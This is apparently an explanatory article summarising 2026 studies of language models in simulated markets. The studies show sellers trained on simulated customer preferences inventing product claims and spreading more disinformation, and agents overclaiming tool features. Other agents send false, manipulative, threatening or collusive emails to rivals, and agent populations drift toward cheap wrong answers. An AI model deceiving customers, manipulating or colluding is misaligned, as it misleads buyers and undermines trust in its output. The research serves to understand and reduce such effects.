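For each of 1,024 products, the seller model wrote two sales pitches. Another AI model played 20 customers with different personalities, who explained their thoughts and chose between the pitches. El and Zou then trained the seller on the pitches most customers preferred. In a second version, they also trained it to predict the customers' thoughts. The trained sellers then wrote pitches for 1,024 new products, and a third model, GPT-4o, checked whether the pitches misrepresented the products. The sellers had instructions to stay truthful throughout.

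| Seller and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Deceptive pitches before | Deceptive pitches after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, winning pitches | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Qwen, pitches and thoughts | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Llama, winning pitches | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Llama, pitches and thoughts | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |

In one example, the untrained model did not mention what a watch case was made of. After the second kind of training, the model described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which was not in the product description.

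El and Zou ran similar tests with election messages and social media posts. Harmful content rose after training in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. The exception was disinformation in Llama's social media posts, which fell. The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose from 1.66% to 4.79%.

The sales results are weaker than the paper's summary suggests. The summary pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different kinds of training. The 14.0% rise is from 2.28% to 2.60% of pitches, or about three more deceptive pitches in a thousand. GPT-4o checked each set of pitches three times, and two of those checks found exactly the same rate before and after training. Qwen became more deceptive but won hardly any more contests, so its results don't show that deception helped it win.

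El and Zou got better evidence when they repeated the experiment with a simulated audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of personal biographies. Deceptive sales pitches became more common in all four combinations of model and training. For Llama with the second kind of training, the rate rose from 2.44% to 3.58%, and every measurement after training was higher than every measurement before it. With this audience, disinformation in election messages did not rise on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

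El and Zou also asked people to choose between pitches by Llama before and after training. They preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, so what it learned from simulated customers also worked on people. Neither the people nor the simulated customers received a product, so they judged only what the pitches promised. The clicks and sales that the ad auction learns from likewise reflect only what the ad promised. El and Zou suggest that real users who know more about a product might punish invented claims, which could reduce the effect.

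### Competition without training

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found that competing models can become misleading without any such training. In its experimental markets, AI sellers described real data-gathering tools and AI buyers chose among them. The sellers' only instruction was to get their tool selected more often. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which ones worked.

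Sellers based on all five models tested began claiming features that their tools mostly failed to deliver. With four of the models, buyers still found capable tools. With the fifth, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the descriptions became so alike that buyers often chose by position in the list. Their success rate on questions about Amazon products fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from picking at random. This resembles adverse selection, since tools that answered almost nothing won a large share of the choices once buyers couldn't tell good from bad. The wide differences between models suggest that competition alone doesn't determine the result.

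*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,583 emails between AI agents that ran competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation. Nobody had told the agents to deceive, yet 12.6% of the emails contained false claims (the most common problem), manipulation, threats or attempts at collusion. Agents were more likely to send such emails when their stock was low or after receiving one. The recipients were rivals, not customers, so the rate can't be applied to advertising.

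*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest parallel to the auction's lack of intent. The researchers gave arithmetic problems to groups of 20 AI agents that differed only in their written instructions. Each agent earned the same payment for any answer, right or wrong, and paid for every token (a word or piece of a word) it wrote. The researchers replaced bankrupt agents with new ones, whose instructions were reworded copies of the most profitable survivors' instructions.

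Over 25 rounds, accuracy fell from 37% to 10%, because agents that worked through the problem wrote more and went bankrupt. In a market that fined wrong answers, accuracy rose to 94%. The agents never learned how the market paid them and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not have planned this. Arithmetic is far simpler than advertising, but the experiment isolates the mechanism well. The first market selected for wrong answers by rewarding cheap ones, although no rule favoured wrong answers and no agent was trying to give them.

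Changing what sellers stand to lose can reduce deception, as it did in the market with fines for wrong answers. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) compared two kinds of simulated market, one where AI sellers had only a reputation to protect and one that added warranties. With warranties, deception stayed near zero when sellers faced higher platform fees or heavy debts, but in a price war it rose to about the same level as in the markets without warranties.
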